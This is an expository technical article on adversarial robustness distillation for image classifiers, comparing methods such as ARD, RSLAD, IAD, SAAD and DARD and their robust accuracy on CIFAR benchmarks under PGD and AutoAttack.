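Defensive distillation trains both of its networks only on clean inputs. Since 2019, researchers have used distillation within adversarial training, where a student learns from a robust teacher while training on adversarial examples. This method, called adversarial robustness distillation, is mainly intended to make small networks robust, because adversarial training works much better on large ones.

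### Adversarially Robust Distillation

Most later methods build on ARD, which Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. It has five steps:

1. Train a teacher adversarially.
2. Run the teacher on the unaltered training inputs and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. For each batch, attack the student in its current state with PGD, looking for perturbations that raise its loss on the correct labels.
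4. Compare the student's probabilities on the attacked inputs with the teacher's on the unaltered ones.
5. Update the student to reduce the difference, and repeat with the next batch.

Write $S_T$ and $R_T$ for the probabilities of the student and the robust teacher at temperature $T$. The student's parameters $\theta$ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S_T(x+\delta),\,R_T(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(S_T(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

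where $\delta$ is the perturbation from step 3, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $L$ is the cross-entropy with the hard label. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to 1, so the hard labels guide only the attack. The first term closely resembles the robustness term in TRADES, except that the soft label comes from a separate teacher instead of the network itself.

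ARD has little in common with defensive distillation beyond the use of soft labels:

| | Defensive distillation | ARD |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Ordinary network, trained at a high temperature | Adversarially trained network |
| Student | Same architecture as the teacher | Usually much smaller |
| Student's training inputs | Unaltered | Attacked, with new perturbations for each batch |
| Temperature | No protection unless it is high | Matters little |
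| Purpose | Make a network harder to attack | Pass a large network's robustness to a small one |

Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, but they trained their teacher in the usual way, so its logits are of ordinary size. The student divides its own logits by the same temperature as the teacher's, so it learns to match logits of that size. In defensive distillation, the teacher was itself trained at a high temperature, which enlarged its logits. The student copied these larger logits, and the resulting saturated softmax made the defence look robust.

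This difference probably also explains the result of one of their control experiments. They distilled an ordinary ResNet-18 at a temperature of 30 and found that the student classified 0.0% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. They present this as confirmation that defensive distillation fails. If the teacher had been trained at a high temperature, the same attack might well have failed because of masked gradients.

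### What the student learns from unaltered images

Goldblum and colleagues also distilled robust teachers without attacking the student during training. This worked surprisingly well on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher. The teacher's robust accuracy was 44.46%, and a student with the same architecture reached 40.13%. A MobileNetV2 student, a network designed for mobile phones with about a fifth as many parameters, reached 38.21%.

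The next table separates the effect of the labels from that of the attacks, using MobileNetV2's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. The figure for hard labels on unaltered images comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), and the others come from Goldblum and colleagues.

| Labels | Trained on unaltered images | Trained on attacked images |
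|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.0% | 46.90% |
| Soft labels from an ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 44.61% |
| Soft labels from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 38.21% | 50.22% |

Training on adversarial examples accounts for most of the robustness. With hard labels, it raises robust accuracy from zero to 46.90%. Compared with hard labels, a robust teacher's soft labels add 3.3 points, while soft labels from an ordinary teacher, the kind used in defensive distillation, lower accuracy by 2.3 points. The attacks must also target the student. When Goldblum and colleagues extended the clean-image method with adversarial examples made against the teacher, robust accuracy rose only from 38.21% to 38.33%.

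The good result on unaltered images did not extend to other teachers. A larger adversarially trained teacher, WideResNet-34-10, had 45.75% robust accuracy, but its MobileNetV2 student reached only 5.46%. With a TRADES-trained teacher of the same size, the student reached 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%.

The 5.46% student had a clean accuracy of 92.49%, well above its teacher's 84.41% and about what ordinary training gives this network. A likely explanation is that the large teacher was so confident on its training images that its soft labels were nearly hard, and the student learned from them as it would from ordinary labels. With the ResNet-18 teacher, mixing hard labels into the loss at a weight of just 5% had a similar effect, raising clean accuracy from 76.86% to 91.58% and cutting robust accuracy from 38.21% to 9.65%.

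ARD still worked with these difficult teachers. MobileNetV2 reached 50.42% with the TRADES-trained teacher. On CIFAR-100, it reached 27.64%, compared with 22.80% for adversarial training alone. However, ARD took 41 hours on one graphics processor, as long as adversarial training, while distillation on unaltered images took five hours.

In some experiments, the student was more robust than its teacher. Distilling the ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 with ARD raised robust accuracy from 44.46% to 51.21%. Part of this gain is probably due to a weak teacher, because Zi and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 49.11% under a similar attack.

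Goldblum and colleagues also tested ARD against PGD with 1,000 steps and with 100 random restarts, and it kept its lead of about 3.5 points over adversarial training. These attacks follow the gradient of the network's loss. Later tests with AutoAttack, which also includes a gradient-free attack, support the result. In Zi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 49.19% under AutoAttack when trained with ARD and 45.83% with PGD training. TRADES, which doesn't use a teacher, scored 49.23%.

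### Robust soft labels throughout

Zi and colleagues noticed that the more robust methods used soft labels in more parts of the training. PGD training has only hard labels, TRADES has soft labels from the network itself, and ARD has soft labels from a stronger network. Their own method, RSLAD, removes hard labels entirely:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),R(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),R(x)\big)$$

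The attacked input $x'$ is now the one that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's output on the clean input, so the attack also uses the teacher's soft labels. The temperature stays at 1 because Zi and colleagues found that a higher one was no longer necessary.

RSLAD brought a ResNet-18 to 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher. On CIFAR-100 it reached 26.70%, compared with 21.79% for PGD training and 23.94% for TRADES. RSLAD's 300 epochs of training helped a little, since ARD also improved from 49.19% to 49.70% when trained for that long.

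Papernot and colleagues had credited defensive distillation's success to the similarities between classes in the teacher's probabilities. Zi and colleagues tested the value of such information under adversarial training by running RSLAD with three kinds of soft label:

| Soft labels | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed smoothing of the hard labels | 47.88% | 43.92% |
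| Probabilities from an ordinary teacher | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Probabilities from a robust teacher | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Soft labels from an ordinary teacher worked less well than fixed label smoothing, which contains no information about which classes are similar. So a soft label's value depends on the network that produced it. Zi and colleagues conclude that non-robust soft labels cannot improve robustness. This conclusion is too strong for fixed smoothing, which at its best epoch scored two points higher than PGD training with hard labels, although the two runs also differed in other ways.

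### When the teacher is wrong

A teacher trains against its own adversarial examples, not the student's. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that the teacher's accuracy on the student's attacked images falls as the student becomes more robust. In their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), the student therefore relies partly on its own predictions. The version based on ARD adds a term that pulls the student's output on the attacked image towards its own output on the unaltered one. The weight of this term is

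$$\gamma = 1 - p^{\,\beta}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability for the correct class on the attacked image, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If $p$ is 0.5, the extra term has a weight of 0.07. If $p$ is 0.01, the weight is still only 0.37, while the teacher's term keeps a weight of 1. The correction is therefore mild even when the teacher is almost certainly wrong.

Distilling an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 improved robustness only slightly on CIFAR-10. A PGD-trained teacher scored 46.70% under AutoAttack, while its students scored 48.05% with ARD and 48.66% with IAD. With a TRADES-trained teacher, the three figures were 49.47%, 49.92% and 50.17%.

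The teacher's input also matters. ARD and RSLAD use the teacher's output on the unaltered image, while some other methods use its output on the attacked image. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that RSLAD keeps some robustness even with an ordinary teacher, whereas a method using the teacher's output on attacked images loses all of it. An ordinary teacher may misclassify the attacked image, and the student then learns the mistake. When Goldblum and colleagues gave attacked images to a robust teacher, the student's clean and robust accuracy both dropped.

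### Soft labels against robust overfitting

Soft labels can also reduce robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy late in adversarial training. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) argue that hard labels cause this decline by training the network to be fully confident on attacked images. Robust networks tend to give smoother probabilities that better match how often they are right. The paper's method gets soft labels by self-distillation, so it needs no separately trained teacher. In *Soften to Defend*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) also have the network refine its own labels, and they link robust overfitting to the memorisation of noisy labels.

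The results from Zi and colleagues support this use of soft labels. Between the best and last epochs, robust accuracy fell by 2.2 points with PGD training but by only 0.2 with RSLAD. It did not fall with TRADES, which uses the network's own soft labels. It fell by four points with fixed smoothing, so soft labels alone do not prevent robust overfitting.

The teacher also must not have overfitted. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and saved it twice, at its most robust epoch and at the end of training. They used each version as the teacher for a new ResNet-18. The earlier teacher reduced robust overfitting in the student, while the later one made it worse.

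### Stronger teachers and weaker students

One might expect the most robust teacher to produce the most robust student. Zi and colleagues had already found otherwise. As they moved to larger teachers, the student's robustness first rose and then fell, which they blamed on the gap in size. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested this explanation with public models from RobustBench, using RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of figures are accuracies under AutoAttack:

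| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 15% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 20% |

The last teacher is the record model from Bartoldson and colleagues. Its student did worse than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher, which scored 46.46%. Teacher size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest teacher produced the weakest student.

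The last column measures how similarly the teacher and student respond to attacks. Lee and Chung call an example transferable if the perturbation used to attack the student moves the teacher's output closer to the teacher's output under its own worst perturbation than to its output on the clean input. Most attacks on the student barely changed the outputs of the two unhelpful teachers, which remained very confident, so their soft labels were close to hard ones. To check that confidence itself does harm, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the correct hard label into a good teacher's output. The student's predictions under attack became steadily more dependent on the particular training data, and robust overfitting increased.

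Their remedy, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on a version of the image altered to fool the student. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. An output split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69. An output that gives one of ten classes 99% and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.08, so its image gets about a ninth of the weight of the first.

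With the record model as the teacher, SAAD raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.34%, compared with 44.42% for RSLAD. Three black-box attacks lowered the accuracy of a SAAD student of another teacher less than AutoAttack did, so there is no sign of gradient masking. With a more suitable teacher, whose own accuracy was only 57.71%, SAAD reached 52.69% and an existing method reached 52.55%. Choosing the right teacher therefore helped more than the new weighting did.

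The problem also seems less general than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, TRADES scored 13.33%. All six older distillation methods beat it by 4 to 9 points, even with a teacher that Lee and Chung classify as ineffective. SAAD reached 23.42%.

### Why robust teachers fail

Lee and Chung (2026) trace the problem to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks for each student architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and attacked each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. A larger network can therefore classify most of these images robustly, because it can use features that a small network cannot.

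A two-class example shows why the teacher's confidence on such images matters. Let $f$ be the student's logit gap in favour of the correct class, $\sigma(f)$ the probability it gives that class, and $p$ the teacher's probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \sigma(f) - p$$

If the student has learned no features that help it classify the image, $f$ is about 0 and $\sigma(f)$ is about 0.5. If the teacher also outputs 0.5, the gradient is about zero and the image has almost no effect on the student. A confident teacher outputs nearly 1, which gives a gradient of about −0.5. Training then keeps increasing $f$ until the student can recognise the image somehow, for example by memorising its noise. Hard labels have the same effect, so the argument also applies to robust overfitting in ordinary adversarial training.

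Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer network. In their model, each image contains noise and one of two robust features, and the student can represent only one of those features. The student learns that feature from either teacher. With the unsure teacher, its robust error on new images containing the feature tends to zero. With the confident teacher, the student also memorises noise that an attacker can exploit, and its robust error is at least about one half.

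The theorem shows that the mechanism is possible, but its assumptions make failure easier. Test attacks may change the whole image, while training attacks may change only the part that contains the feature, so the student never trains on attacks that change the noise. Lee and Chung regard this restriction as an idealisation that makes the failure more significant, but training with attacks on the whole image might discourage memorisation.

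Their experiments on real images are more convincing. They shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training. The network still fitted nearly all of these images under attack, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images reduced robust test accuracy much more. The network had apparently learned nothing from the unlearnable images that generalised to test data.

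The effect also depends on epsilon, as the explanation predicts. At 2/255, only 38 images were unlearnable for a ResNet-18, and students of four teachers had robust accuracies between 79.5% and 81.4%. At 8/255, the students' robust accuracies ranged from 41.9% to 55.5%, and the student of the most confident teacher was the least robust.

Lee and Chung then compared two teachers using five distillation methods, including ARD, IAD and RSLAD. They tested the ResNet-18 students with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the end of training:

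| | Confident teacher | Unsure teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's own accuracy under AutoAttack | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Students' average accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Average loss from robust overfitting (20-step PGD) | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

In a 2025 paper, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 40.85%. Using the unsure teacher raised this score by almost ten percentage points, while using the confident teacher did not improve it. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method, since the five methods differed by at most 5.5 points with the same teacher.

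This suggests that a developer can choose a teacher by training one network with PGD, collecting the training images it misclassifies at its most robust epoch, and picking the teacher whose predictions on those images have the highest entropy. Across 19 public CIFAR-10 models, this entropy correlated above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, while the teacher's robust accuracy predicted the student's poorly.

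### DARD and the size of the gains

*DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the teacher's outputs on the unaltered and attacked images into one soft label, and also changes the attack used in training. Its version of PGD, adapted from an attack on networks that label every pixel of an image, gives correctly classified images more weight at first and gradually shifts weight to misclassified ones. This weighting should matter less for whole-image classification, because PGD uses only the sign of each image's gradient, and multiplying an image's loss by a positive weight does not change that sign.

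With a ResNet-56 as the teacher, a ResNet-18 trained with DARD reached 47.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.63% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 23.44% and 20.85%. Clean accuracy also rose by two to three points. On CIFAR-10 it was 83.56%, still ten points lower than with ordinary training, although Zou and colleagues write that DARD eliminates the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They did not compare DARD with TRADES.

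The next table sets these results beside training without a teacher. All figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | PGD training | TRADES | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD, tested by Zi and colleagues | 45.83% | 49.23% | 49.19% |
| RSLAD | 45.83% | 49.23% | 51.49% |
| IAD, TRADES-trained teacher | 46.70% | 49.47% | 50.17% |
| DARD | 46.63% | not tested | 47.75% |
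| SAAD, record model as teacher | 40.85% | 46.46% | 50.34% |
| SAAD, more suitable teacher | 40.85% | 46.46% | 52.69% |

SAAD's lead over PGD training is large partly because its PGD baseline is about five points lower than in the other studies. That baseline appears to have been measured at the end of training, after robust overfitting, and stopping earlier would recover some of the lost robustness without a teacher. Soft labels from another network add from zero to about six points over TRADES. They are useful for a network that has to be small, but training on synthetic images has made a network of similar size even more robust.

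### Robustness without attacking the student

Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, report much better results from distilling on unaltered images than Goldblum and colleagues did. They trained four copies of a small network, each against a different attack: FGSM, two variants of FGSM with a random start, and PGD. They then used all four as teachers for a student trained only on unaltered images. Each teacher's weight depends on how closely its logits agree with the student's. Ullah and colleagues describe this as favouring the most reliable teachers, but agreement with the student doesn't show that a teacher is right.

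On MNIST, the student classified 92.98% of digits correctly under PGD at an epsilon of 0.1, compared with 90.94% for the PGD-trained teacher. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the figures were 89.92% and 85.91%. Under FGSM, the student did worse than the FGSM-trained teacher on both datasets.

These results are weak evidence of robustness. Ullah and colleagues tested only the four attacks used to train the teachers, not AutoAttack or any logit-based or adaptive attack. When epsilon tripled to 0.3, accuracy under PGD on MNIST fell only to 89.33%, the same accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for a network trained on attacks of that size.

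In another comparison in the study, a student trained from only the PGD-trained teacher scored 90.94% under PGD but 40.91% under FGSM at the same epsilon. This suggests a problem with the attacks, because a single-step attack that beats an iterative one is a sign of masked gradients.

The best evidence that a student can become robust without training on adversarial examples is still a result from Goldblum and colleagues. Their student had 40.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they tested it only with PGD. Other methods match the teacher's gradients or internal features on unaltered images, but Lee and Chung write in their 2025 paper that these methods inherently sacrifice robustness. Even when distillation on unaltered images works, it needs a teacher trained on adversarial examples. A developer who needs many small networks could therefore run adversarial training only once, for the teacher,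 but would have to test each student, because Goldblum and colleagues' procedure produced a student with only 1.30% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.
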